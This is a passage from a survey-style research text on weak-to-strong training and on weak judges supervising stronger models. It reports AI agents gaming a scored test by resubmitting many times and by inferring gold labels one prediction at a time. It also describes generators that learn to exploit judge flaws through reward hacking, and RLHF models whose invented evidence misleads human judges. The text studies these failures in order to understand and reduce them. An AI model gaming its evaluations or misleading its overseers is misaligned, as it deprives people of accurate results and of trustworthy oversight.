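Weak-to-strong training has also become a test of whether AI can do alignment research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to raise the performance gap recovered (PGR) on the task of predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 23%. The agents reached 97% in five days, for about $18,000.

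Several of the agents' methods use the student's own opinion to work out which labels are wrong. One of them, which reached 78%, estimates the supervisor's error rates for each type of example and combines its label with the student's view using Bayes' rule. Suppose the student gives reply A an 80% chance of being better, but the supervisor chooses B. If the supervisor picks the better reply 65% of the time, the new probability for A is

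0.80 × 0.35 / (0.80 × 0.35 + 0.20 × 0.65) ≈ 0.68.

The student then trains on a target that still favors A, but less strongly. Like the confidence loss, this works only if the student's initial prediction is informative.

The 97% result is probably too high. The agents could submit predictions for scoring an unlimited number of times, so they could adapt their methods to the test questions. Some tried many random starting points and kept the best, and some worked out individual gold labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the researchers detected and disqualified entries that gamed the test.

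Wen and colleagues also tried the two best methods on new tasks. The best reached a PGR of 94% on judging maths answers and 47% on judging code. The other reached 75% on maths but made the student worse on code. When they tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, accuracy rose by half a percentage point, which could be chance. The gains on small models may therefore depend on details of those models and datasets. They think they may have failed to draw out Sonnet 4's knowledge because they asked it to choose a reply without reasoning first.

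### Objections to the comparison with people

A student may surpass its supervisor because models like GPT-4 have already learned from text by people who were far better at these tasks than the small supervisor models. Burns and colleagues found that the largest models did about as well on many of the language tasks after seeing five examples as after fine-tuning, so most of the knowledge was easy to draw out. A system more capable than any person could not have learned its extra abilities from human text, and those abilities might be harder to draw out.

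One objection is that the student may already have seen the task's answers in pretraining. "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" reports a test of this with images, in which AlexNet, an older image classifier, supervised a newer model that had learned from images without any labels. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time and the student 64.2%. The same newer model trained on correct labels reached 74.9%, so the student recovered about 42% of the gap between AlexNet and that ceiling. This shows that a student can surpass its supervisor even when its pretraining included no labels. It only partly answers the objection, though, because the categories were ordinary objects that people recognize easily.

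Future models may also be much better at imitating people than GPT-4 was at imitating small models, since they learn from enormous amounts of human writing. A model that can predict exactly what its supervisor would say can match the labels without using anything else it knows. The test that put the supervisor's verdict in the prompt suggests how poor the results could then be.

Finally, all of these tasks have gold labels, which researchers used to train the supervisors, compare methods and calculate the PGR. Burns and colleagues reduced the risk of tuning their methods to the answers by setting aside GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets until late in the project. But on a task where nobody can check the answers, developers would have no ceiling model and no way to confirm that a student's disagreements with its supervisor were improvements.

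A student can surpass its supervisor and still lose ability from the training. On chess, some students trained on labels from very weak supervisors were more accurate than those supervisors but less accurate than the same model without any fine-tuning.

### From labels to selection

In some of the language datasets, the supervisor was itself a weak judge. Burns and colleagues paired each multiple-choice question with each of its possible answers, and the model had to predict whether the answer was correct. The student became a better judge than the supervisor by training on the supervisor's labels. A developer could train a student the same way and use it to filter a generator's outputs.

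Whether this is worthwhile depends on the PGR. The example judge, with a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.30, is right 75% of the time on an equal mix of correct and wrong answers. If a stronger model trained on gold verdicts would be right 90% of the time, a PGR of 80% means that a student trained on the weak judge's verdicts would be right 87% of the time. Such a student could have, for example, a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.16. Using it to filter the outputs of a generator that is 60% accurate would give a precision of 0.89, compared with 0.80 for the weak judge. With a PGR of 10%, as in reward modelling, precision would rise only to about 0.81.

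These results are less encouraging for a generator that trains directly on the outputs a weak judge accepts. Students improve partly because some of their supervisor's mistakes are hard for them to reproduce. But when a judge only selects outputs, the generator itself made every mistake in the training set, so it can reproduce them. It therefore has no obvious protection against a kind of mistake that the judge keeps accepting, though none of these experiments tests this directly.

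A judge that only selects from a stronger model's outputs adds no wrong answers of its own. A supervisor that solves 7% of chess puzzles would label most of them with wrong moves, but it might still be useful for filtering a stronger model's moves.

Some newer methods use a weak model to score a stronger model's outputs instead of writing labels for it. *Allspark* (2026) describes one called Direct-OPD. Developers first train a weak model with reinforcement learning. The strong model then writes answers, and each answer's reward is

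log(probability after training / probability before training),

using the weak model's probabilities. An answer that the weak model became five times more likely to give earns a reward of about 1.6. The weak model may be very unlikely to write that answer itself, as long as its training moved it in the right direction.

Burns and colleagues measured their reward models' accuracy on a fixed set of replies but did not train a generator against those models. A student that recovers most of the gap on such a test could still be a poor judge once a generator adapts to its scores.

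## How can training amplify the judge's mistakes?

Suppose a judge's only mistake is to accept every wrong answer that ends with a confident summary, and 10% of the generator's wrong answers end that way. The generator can earn more reward by ending every answer with such a summary, which will push the judge's false positive rate from 10% towards 100%. If the judge instead accepted a random 10% of wrong answers, the generator couldn't raise that rate by changing how it writes.

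*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the output is correct, and systematic if it also depends on the question or on how the output looks. Random errors keep the judge's true and false positive rates constant throughout training. If something in the question triggers a systematic error, the generator cannot learn to cause it, because developers choose the questions. If something in the output triggers the error, the generator can learn to produce that trigger.

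Random errors do the least harm, as the fixed-noise theory predicts. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained models to write code while flipping some of the unit-test results. According to *Checking the Checkers*, flipping up to 15% of the results, with each flip applied to a whole group of attempts, lowered the best score by less than 2 points. Flipping 10% of the results separately for each attempt lowered it by 3 to 4.7 points. These controlled flips don't model a blind spot that persists throughout training.

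### A blind spot that the average hides

Suppose a judge marks a generator's answers to 100 prompts. On 90 of them it has a TPR of 0.85 and an FPR of 0.15, so J is 0.7. On the other ten it believes something false about the subject and accepts only 25% of correct answers but 75% of wrong ones, so J is −0.5. The average J is

0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.58,

which is better than most of the language-model judges described so far.

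The generator starts out right 80% of the time on every prompt. In each round, developers keep the same number of accepted answers per prompt, and the generator learns to imitate them exactly. Each round therefore multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, on the 90 prompts and by 0.25/0.75, or one third, on the ten.

| Round | Accuracy on the 90 prompts | Accuracy on the ten | Overall accuracy |
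|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 96% | 57% | 92% |
| 2 | 99% | 31% | 92% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 13% | 91% |
| Limit | 100% | 0% | 90% |

After one round, the generator still answers the ten prompts correctly more than half the time, but after three rounds it has nearly lost the ability to answer them. A developer who tracked only overall accuracy would see a large improvement followed by a slight dip. If the generator had started at 95% accuracy, training with the same judge would eventually have made it worse overall.

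Reinforcement learning leads to the same limits, because the equation from Rad and colleagues applies to each prompt separately. The direction of learning on a prompt depends on J for that prompt, not on the average over all prompts. However, the equation doesn't account for a model using the same parameters for every prompt. What the generator learns from the 90 prompts might protect it on the ten, or its new mistakes might spread to similar questions.

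A blind spot doesn't grow if J stays positive and the generator can't exploit the error. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, the share of wrongly rewarded programs stayed flat even when training ran twice as long.

### Errors that the generator can trigger

Egashira and colleagues tested each type of error on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The generators were Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B. The judge was a program that knew the right answers, and the researchers gave it one deliberate flaw at a time. With a flawless judge, the generators' accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%.

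| The judge's flaw | Effect on the generator |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Accepts answers that are nearly right | Accuracy stalls below its potential |
| Accepts any answer containing a certain polite word | Accuracy stalls below its potential |
| Accepts any answer naming a certain programming language | Accuracy collapses |

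*Checking the Checkers* reports that the generator's final accuracy was 85.6% with a flawless judge, 64.3% with one that rewarded a polite word, and 0.6% with one that rewarded the name of a programming language. Both flawed judges rewarded a single word, but the two words affected the generator's arithmetic differently. The generator could say something polite and still do the sum correctly. Once nearly every answer contained the polite word, nearly every answer earned the same reward, and the generator could learn little more from training. To include the programming language's name, the generator began writing imitation code followed by a made-up result, so the reward trained it to stop doing arithmetic.

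Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage. They calculate each output's advantage as if the judge were perfect, then average it over the outputs that contain the trigger. For example, if half of a group's answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If one correct answer and three wrong ones contain the trigger, the conditional advantage is (1 − 3)/4 = −0.5. Common triggers led to collapse when their conditional advantage was negative and to stalling when it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear.

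The judge's initial error rate did not predict which of these would happen. In one test, the judge accepted answers within a certain distance above or below the truth. In another, it accepted them on only one side, which halved the range of wrong answers it accepted. The one-sided judge did more damage, especially to OLMo3-7B, probably because it taught the generator to err consistently in one direction.

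### Why stronger optimization makes it worse

Suppose one output in 1,000 contains a flaw that the judge scores above every correct answer. How often the flaw appears in the training data depends on how strongly the developers select for high scores. In the last two rows of the table, the judge scores flawed outputs 2 points higher than all others. Each output is weighted by exp(s/β), where s is its score, as in reinforcement learning with a penalty of size β for drifting from the starting model.

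| Selection method | Share of selected outputs with the flaw |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| One filtering pass that keeps 60% of outputs | 0.2% |
| Best of 10 | 1% |
| Best of 1,000 | 63% |
| Reinforcement learning, β = 1 | 0.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, β = 0.2 | 96% |

A filter treats good and extreme scores almost the same, so the flaw stays rare. Best-of-n ranking selects the highest score, and a larger n makes extreme scores more likely. Reinforcement learning with a large penalty optimizes the score less strongly than best of 1,000, but in practice reinforcement learning can optimize it much more strongly than either filtering or ranking. Each update starts from the generator that the previous update produced, so training can reach outputs that were extremely rare at the beginning.

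Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to carefully measure this effect in language models. Human judgments were too expensive to collect in the quantities they needed, so they treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it and used these as judges. The main generator had 1.2 billion parameters, so some judges were larger than the generator and others smaller.

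They measured how far selection had moved the generator by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. For best-of-n ranking it is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

or 1.4 for n = 10 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the true score followed

d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

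where α and β are constants fitted to each judge (this β is not the penalty above). If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the true score under best-of-n peaks at d = 2, which takes about 150 samples, and then falls. Beyond d = 4, the selected outputs are worse than the generator's ordinary ones. The judge's own score keeps rising throughout, so nothing in it marks the peak.

Larger judges and judges trained on more data allowed more optimization before the decline. The researchers chose the formula for best-of-n using data up to n = 1,000, and it also predicted the results at n = 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods like DPO, using GPT-4's preferences as the ground truth.

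Random noise can't easily explain the decline. Suppose a judge's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. Gao and colleagues show that each extra point of score then brings, on average, an extra

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

points of quality. If the two variances are equal, that is half a point. Selecting harder gives disappointing returns, but it never makes the outputs worse. For the true score to fall, the noise must have a less convenient distribution, or the judge must be making systematic errors at the top of its range.

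### Judge hacking on school maths

Gao and colleagues' generators improved before they declined, but in most of Wang's runs the generator's accuracy hardly improved. The run with the 0.6-billion-parameter judge was one of 12 generator-judge pairings on GSM8K. In the other 11, the judge was at least as large as the generator. No judge saw the answer key, and none changed during training.

The table shows the seven judges used to train the 0.5-billion-parameter generator, which initially solved 33% of 200 held-out problems. AUC is the probability that a judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wang measured each judge's AUC on the generator's own answers before training.

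| Judge | AUC | Answers accepted, before → after | Accuracy after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 68% → 100% | 9% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.76 | 62% → 100% | 2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 | 60% → 91% | 11% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.83 | 59% → 94% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 60% → 88% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 57% → 91% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 47% → 58% | 33% |

The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge ended up accepting every answer from the generator, though almost none were correct. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, accuracy stayed flat, but even that judge accepted about 47% of wrong answers late in training, up from 16% at the start. The accepted mistakes were ordinary-looking solutions with a bad setup or an arithmetic slip, so a quick look at the outputs would not have revealed the problem.

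The 1.5-billion-parameter generator improved when Wang trained it with the answer key instead of the judges, so the judges were the reason it didn't improve with them. The smaller generator gained only 2.2 points with the answer key, with an interval from −1.5 to 5.9, so we can't attribute its lack of progress to the judges. We can attribute the collapses in its accuracy to them, because its accuracy did not collapse with the answer key.

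Early in training, the generator also seemed to improve more than it had. In 11 of the 12 pairings, its sampled answers became more accurate before getting worse. But when Wang checked four of these pairings at step 50, greedy accuracy had barely changed. The generator had mostly learned to give its usual answer more consistently, which is called sharpening. The same thing happened in training with the answer key.

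### Is it the capability gap or the judge?

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* argues that reward hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the generator. The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class generator on competition-style maths against a smaller judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved about 67% of the problems. The generator started slightly below that level and soon passed it. Its accuracy peaked at about 73%, then fell while the reward kept rising. Training on the answer key reached 77%. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the generator hacked it sooner.

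This is the clearest evidence that a generator can hack a judge weaker than itself, but it can't show that the gap in ability is the cause, because weakening a judge both widens the gap and makes the judge's verdicts worse.

To separate the two explanations, Wang specified in advance two pairs of runs for which they predict different results. In one pair, a 3-billion-parameter judge marked the 0.5-billion-parameter generator, and a 7-billion-parameter judge marked the 1.5-billion-parameter generator. The smaller judge was further ahead of its generator, so if the gap matters most, it should have taken at least as long to fail. But it failed much sooner, with its FPR covering 30% of the distance from its starting value to 100% after about 17 steps, compared with 45 steps for the larger judge, which had the higher AUC. The other pair gave the same result.

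Across all 12 pairings, judges with a higher AUC tended to accept fewer additional wrong answers (a correlation of −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14). The capability gap was more weakly correlated with additional wrong answers accepted, at −0.30, and the interval included zero. But 12 pairings are too few to establish that AUC is the better predictor.

Gao and colleagues' results also suggest that the judge's own quality matters. They held the judge fixed and replaced the 1.2-billion-parameter generator with one of 6 billion. The true score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the judge's score and the true score differed by about the same amount. They compared only two generators, though. *Checking the Checkers* describes another study in which judges that were at most 81% accurate made the generator worse, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

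The main weakness of Wang's evidence is that only one of the judges was smaller than its generator. That judge reached the 30% mark after 18 steps, and a 1.5-billion-parameter judge with a similar AUC reached it after 17, so being smaller did no apparent harm. But the smaller judge was barely weaker than its generator, and both judges ended up accepting almost everything, so the final results couldn't show a difference between them.

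The two explanations also overlap. In Wang's data, all four judges that graded both generators had a lower AUC on the stronger generator's answers. A wider gap may therefore cause hacking partly by making the judge less accurate. If so, a developer should care most about the judge's accuracy on the current generator's outputs, because that accuracy already reflects the gap's effect on the judge's verdicts. Nobody has yet tested this with a judge far weaker than its generator.

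### Which flaw the generator finds first

A judge may have many flaws that training never reaches. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predicted which one the generator would exploit first from a quantity they call exposure:

exposure = how often the generator produces the pattern × how often the judge accepts it.

Suppose a generator writes 256 answers per training step. One useless pattern appears in 2% of them and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, so it is rewarded about three times per step. Another appears in 0.5% and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, so it is rewarded about once. The second has the higher false positive rate, but the generator will probably exploit the first because it is rewarded more often.

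Lyu and colleagues tested 14 text patterns known to fool judges, none of which contained mathematical work. The generator was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The seven judges had between 0.5 and 35 billion parameters and saw the correct answer, so they only had to compare it with the generator's. The generator exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first flaw it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The false positive rate alone identified the right flaw in 6 of those runs, and how often the generator produced each pattern identified it in 2.

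They also ran six tests with just two patterns each, chosen so that exposure and one of the simpler predictors gave different predictions. They recorded their predictions in advance, and all six were right. Exposure was less useful for predicting later changes, since in some runs a pattern with a higher FPR displaced the first one.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. Under GRPO, if the judge accepts a share q of the answers in a group, each accepted answer gets an advantage of

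√((1 − q)/q).

This value is 2 on hard problems, where the judges accepted about 20% of answers, and 0.75 on easy ones, where they accepted about 64%. A useless answer that the judge accepts therefore gets much more weight in training when the generator rarely earns a reward with a good answer.

The results are evidence against choosing a judge by its general accuracy or size. A fine-tuned judge was more accurate on ordinary answers than the original version (98% against 93%), but on hard problems the generator exploited it in all three runs, compared with one of three for the original. The generator never exploited a judge with 0.5 billion parameters, which almost never accepted any of the patterns, but it did exploit one with 7 billion.

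These patterns appeared in only 19 of the generator's 174,760 answers before the researchers added them to its fine-tuning data, where they replaced about a quarter of the examples in the main runs. Without this step, the generator did not exploit any flaws in 300 training steps. Lyu and colleagues therefore show which of the available flaws a generator will learn to exploit, but not how often it will find one unaided. Wang's generators did not need these added examples because they already made the fluent mistakes that their judges accepted.

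### When the judges are people

Training can also make a generator's mistakes harder for people to catch. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two 7-billion-parameter models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a stand-in for human judgment as the reward. One model read passages of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs.

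Training used automated rewards in place of human judgments. For the reading task, the researchers used a reward model trained either on people's verdicts on similar arguments or on general preferences between chatbot replies. For programming, a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest unit tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

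The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the reading answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. These judges were weak mainly because of the time limit. They judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. The FPR covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Judges' FPR |
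|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, approval rose while the models' correctness barely changed. In the first row, people choosing between two answers went from slightly better than guessing to worse than guessing. They put in as much effort as before, using the full three minutes on the reading task and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained reading model backed its wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and more likely to pass the tests people thought of.

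When Wen and colleagues trained models on the true verdicts, correctness improved and the models' wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the imperfect rewards caused the problem.

Later work casts doubt on how natural those rewards were. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the passages to roughly a tenth of their length during training. They estimate that this removed the information needed to answer 86–88% of the questions. The reward models weren't given the passage at all. Since the generator usually couldn't work out the right answer and the judge couldn't recognize it, training could reward little except sounding persuasive.

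A repeat of the reading experiment for the general-preference reward gave both models the passage and used a newer generator that reasoned before answering. The generator's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When the passages were removed again but the other changes were kept, the generator learned very little, but it didn't show the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy. The newer model or the reasoning must therefore explain part of the difference. The human study, the other reading experiment and the programming training weren't repeated, although about a third of the programming problems had also been cut short.

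The second version of the critique *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* includes the reply from Wen and colleagues, who argue that popular training software often cuts long inputs short, and that hiding the passage from the reward model simulates a person who has no time to read it.

The critique doesn't undermine the finding that people accepted more of these models' mistakes after the models were trained. But the experiment is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect, because neither the generator nor the judge had enough information to do the task. It is better evidence about what happens when a judge can reward only how convincing an answer sounds. Weak human judges may be in the same position when a question is too hard for them, so the result could still matter in those cases.

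### Why false positives usually do more harm

A filter's false positives put wrong examples into the training set, whereas its false negatives discard good examples, which developers can replace by sampling more.

The difference can be larger in reinforcement learning, because rewards change what the generator produces. If the judge accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, the generator learns to produce more of it, so the judge makes that mistake more often. Mistaken rejections of a certain kind of correct answer become rarer, because the generator learns to produce less of it.

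Egashira and colleagues tested an extreme case in which the judge rejected every correct answer written in English, so its TPR started close to zero. Qwen3 learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. OLMo3 learned to repeat English words in a way that made the language detector fail. Training took longer, but neither generator's accuracy collapsed. When errors were random, Rad and colleagues also got slightly better results at the same J from the judge whose mistakes were all false negatives.

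A judge that wrongly rejects some correct answers can still train a generator, but only if the generator can find other correct answers that the judge accepts. If the judge rejects everything on some topic, the generator gets no reward there and cannot learn. Less extreme false negatives also hurt training. *Checking the Checkers* reports that a generator trained with a rule-based answer checker scored 51.8%, compared with 54.5% after researchers corrected the checker's wrongful rejections.

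False negatives do the most damage on hard problems, where correct answers are scarce and judges reject more of them. *Checking the Checkers* describes a study in which a judge without an answer key rejected 49% of correct answers on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest. If a generator solves a problem 5% of the time and makes eight attempts, it has a 34% chance of producing at least one correct answer. If the judge rejects 49% of correct answers, the chance of rewarding at least one falls to 19%.

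False negatives also make the judge's false positives more harmful. Suppose the judge accepts 5% of wrong answers on the same problem. Without false negatives, about half of the answers it accepts would be correct, but with them, only about a third are. If the TPR on a hard problem drops below the FPR, that problem becomes a harmful blind spot, even if the judge accepts wrong answers no more often there than on other problems.

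## What makes a weak judge more reliable?

Developers who can't replace a weak judge can add a second judge, send doubtful outputs to a more reliable check, have another model point out flaws before the judge decides, or train the judge. All of these have worked in experiments, though mostly for selecting answers at test time. Most need some gold labels or a stronger model, so they reduce but don't eliminate the need for outside help.

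### Requiring two judges to agree

The simplest way to combine two judges is to keep only the outputs that both accept. Suppose each has a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.30, and their errors are unrelated. Then 64% of correct outputs pass both judges (0.80 × 0.80), but only 9% of wrong ones do (0.30 × 0.30). If the generator is right 60% of the time, precision rises from 0.80 with one judge to 0.91 with two.

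The benefit shrinks quickly if the judges make the same mistakes. Suppose 20% of wrong outputs fool both judges every time, and each judge accepts one in eight of the others at random. Each judge's FPR is still 0.30, but the pair's FPR is now 0.21.

| Judges | TPR | FPR | J | Precision | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Two, unrelated errors | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.42 |
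| Two, 20% of wrong outputs fool both | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Two, the same wrong outputs fool both | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.50 |

In the last row, two judges are worse than one, because the second judge removes correct outputs but no wrong ones. Measuring each judge separately gives the same TPR and FPR in every row, so a developer has to run both judges on the same gold-labelled outputs to tell the rows apart. Choosing the second judge from another model family makes shared mistakes less likely, but doesn't rule them out.

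Song and colleagues tried a version of this rule in which each Qwen-2 model judged its own GSM8K answers in three ways: by the probability it gave to the word "Correct", and, after reasoning, by a yes-or-no verdict and by a score out of 10. The judge was as strong as the generator, and the researchers measured the filtered answers without training on them.

For three of the four models, keeping only the answers that passed all three checks worked better than using the best single check. The generation–verification gap rose from 5.3 to 7.6 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, from 4.7 to 5.5 for the 7-billion one, and from 2.5 to about 3.7 for the 72-billion one. The checks' results were only weakly correlated, which is probably why combining them helped. The smallest model's gap fell from 3.4 to 3.1. Two of its checks were nearly useless alone, so they mostly removed answers at random.

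### Weighting judges without an answer key

A weighted vote gives better judges more influence, whereas requiring all judges to agree lets the worst one veto any output. If the judges' errors are independent, each acceptance multiplies the odds that an output is correct by that judge's TPR/FPR, and each rejection multiplies them by (1 − TPR)/(1 − FPR).

Suppose the judge from the example accepts an output, but a second judge, with a TPR of 0.60 and an FPR of 0.50, rejects it, so a simple vote would be tied. The odds that the output is correct start at 1.5. The acceptance multiplies them by 2.67 and the rejection by 0.80, which gives odds of 3.2, or a 76% chance.

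The difficulty is finding each judge's error rates without a large set of gold labels. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, estimate them from how often the judges agree, using a method they call Weaver. Two accurate judges will agree often because both are tracking the truth. If their errors are otherwise unrelated, the share of outputs that both accept exceeds what we would expect from unrelated verdicts by

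a(1 − a) · J₁ · J₂,

where a is the generator's accuracy and J₁ and J₂ are the two judges' values of Youden's index.

Three judges form three pairs, which is enough to find all three values. If a is 0.60 and the pairs' extra agreement is 0.048, 0.024 and 0.0192, the only positive values that fit are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. Their negatives fit equally well, so the method must assume that most judges are better than chance. Weaver solves a larger set of equations like these numerically.

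The weak point is the assumption that the judges' errors are unrelated. If two judges accept the same wrong answers, they agree more often, which raises the equations' estimates of their accuracy. Judges that make the same mistakes could therefore get the most influence.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested Weaver with Llama 3.3 70B, which wrote 100 answers to each question in four benchmarks of maths, science and general knowledge. The 33 judges were reward models and language models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Most were smaller than the generator, and a few were slightly larger. The judges picked one answer per question, and the researchers did not train any model on these choices.

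| How the answer was chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% |
| Highest average score from ten leading reward models | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect judge (pass@100) | 91.9% |

An unweighted average of ten highly ranked reward models was barely better than taking the first answer. Weaver closed most of the gap to a perfect judge. It scored one point above o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025, which answered each question once.

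That one-point lead is fragile, since variants of Weaver with different thresholds and rules for dropping bad judges averaged from 79% to 88%. Weaver also used gold labels for about 1% of the questions (five to ten per benchmark) to estimate the generator's accuracy and set thresholds. Learning the weights directly would require far more labels. When the researchers tried it with 1% of the labels, accuracy was about 20 points lower than with all of them.

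Weaver also improved results with smaller models, but left more of the potential gain unrealized. With Llama 3.1 8B as the generator and judges of at most 8 billion parameters, it reached 70.0%, compared with 57.2% for choosing the most common answer and 97.4% for a perfect judge. Three of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, so some correct answers among the 100 were probably lucky guesses.

Running 33 judges on every answer takes a lot of compute, so the researchers trained a model with 400 million parameters to imitate Weaver's combined score. It kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy, although it had less than 1% of the generator's parameters and could not have written the answers itself. This is the clearest case in the study of a weak judge selecting well for a much stronger generator. But its skill came from the larger judges, and the researchers tested it on the same kinds of questions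 it had learned from. They also didn't use it as a reward, which a generator could learn to exploit.

### Sending doubtful outputs to a better check

A judge that gives scores doesn't have to decide every case. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) study a policy that can accept an output, reject it, or send it to a slower but more trustworthy check, such as a person. They call the first check weak, meaning inexpensive to run rather than less capable than the generator.

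Their analysis starts with a calibrated judge, meaning that 80% of the outputs it scores at 0.8 are correct, 30% of those it scores at 0.3 are correct, and so on. Let w be the score and a the generator's accuracy, and let the strong check cost 1. The expected costs of acting on the score alone are

λ₁(1 − w)/(1 − a) for accepting, and λ₂w/a for rejecting,

where λ₁ and λ₂ set how heavily the developers penalize false positives and false negatives. The best policy takes the cheapest of the three options for each output.

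Suppose a is 0.60, λ₁ is 4 and λ₂ is 3. The penalty for accepting is then 10(1 − w), which is less than 1 when the score w is above 0.9. The penalty for rejecting is 5w, which is less than 1 when w is below 0.2. The policy therefore accepts above 0.9, rejects below 0.2 and sends everything in between to the strong check. Kiyani and colleagues prove that a calibrated judge always leads to a two-threshold policy like this one.

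The judge's scores must be calibrated and must also separate good outputs from bad ones. A judge that gave every output a score of 0.6 would be perfectly calibrated for this generator, but the policy would send every output to the strong check. The judge saves money only if many of its scores are close to 0 or 1.

Real judges are rarely calibrated, and a generator's outputs change during training. Kiyani and colleagues therefore designed an algorithm that adjusts the thresholds as results come in from the strong check. It also sends a small random share of the high-scoring and low-scoring outputs to that check. Without these audits, a developer would never learn that the judge had started confidently accepting wrong answers, as in judge hacking.

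They prove that the error rates stay near the developers' targets, regardless of the judge's quality or how the outputs change. The guarantee is loose at first. If the algorithm audits 10% of the confident cases, with a step size of 0.05 and 95% confidence, then under the guarantee the FPR can exceed its target by up to about 35 percentage points after 1,000 wrong outputs and 3 points after 100,000. In their experiments, the error rates were usually within a point of the target.

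The guarantee also covers only the average error over all outputs. A judge could be wrong about every question on one topic without pushing that average above the target, so the systematic errors that do the most harm in training could remain.

The experiments selected answers at test time. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers, and DeepSeek-Chat was the weak judge, though it is probably the stronger model of the two. The strong check had access to the correct solutions. On small Sudoku puzzles, which GPT-4o-mini filled in one number at a time, using the strong check on every move solved 44.2% of puzzles and took 5.3 strong checks per puzzle. The policy solved 43.1% with 2.9 strong checks per puzzle, and the weak judge alone solved 33.6%.

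The savings were smaller on the hardest maths problems, where the policy reached 60% accuracy with 2 strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5% with 2.8 checks. The judge was less decisive on these problems, giving correct answers an average score of 0.64, compared with 0.90 on much easier problems.

Developers building a training set can also discard doubtful outputs and generate more. This works well on easy problems, but on hard ones it would discard the rare correct answers that would help the generator most. When strong checks are limited, they are therefore probably best used on hard problems.

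### Giving the judge a critic

A judge may miss a mistake that it could confirm if someone pointed it out. For example, a judge might not think to test a program on an empty list, but could easily check what the program does with one. In debate and critique, another model argues about the answer before the judge decides, which is meant to bring such mistakes to the judge's attention.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) recounts that in earlier studies, debate helped when the debaters could see evidence hidden from the judge, but had little or no effect when the judge could see everything. The paper tested the second, harder case with 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. A strong model wrote an answer and argued for it. The same model, acting as critic, then agreed or disagreed and gave its reasons, and a weaker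 model judged whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge heard only from the answer's author.

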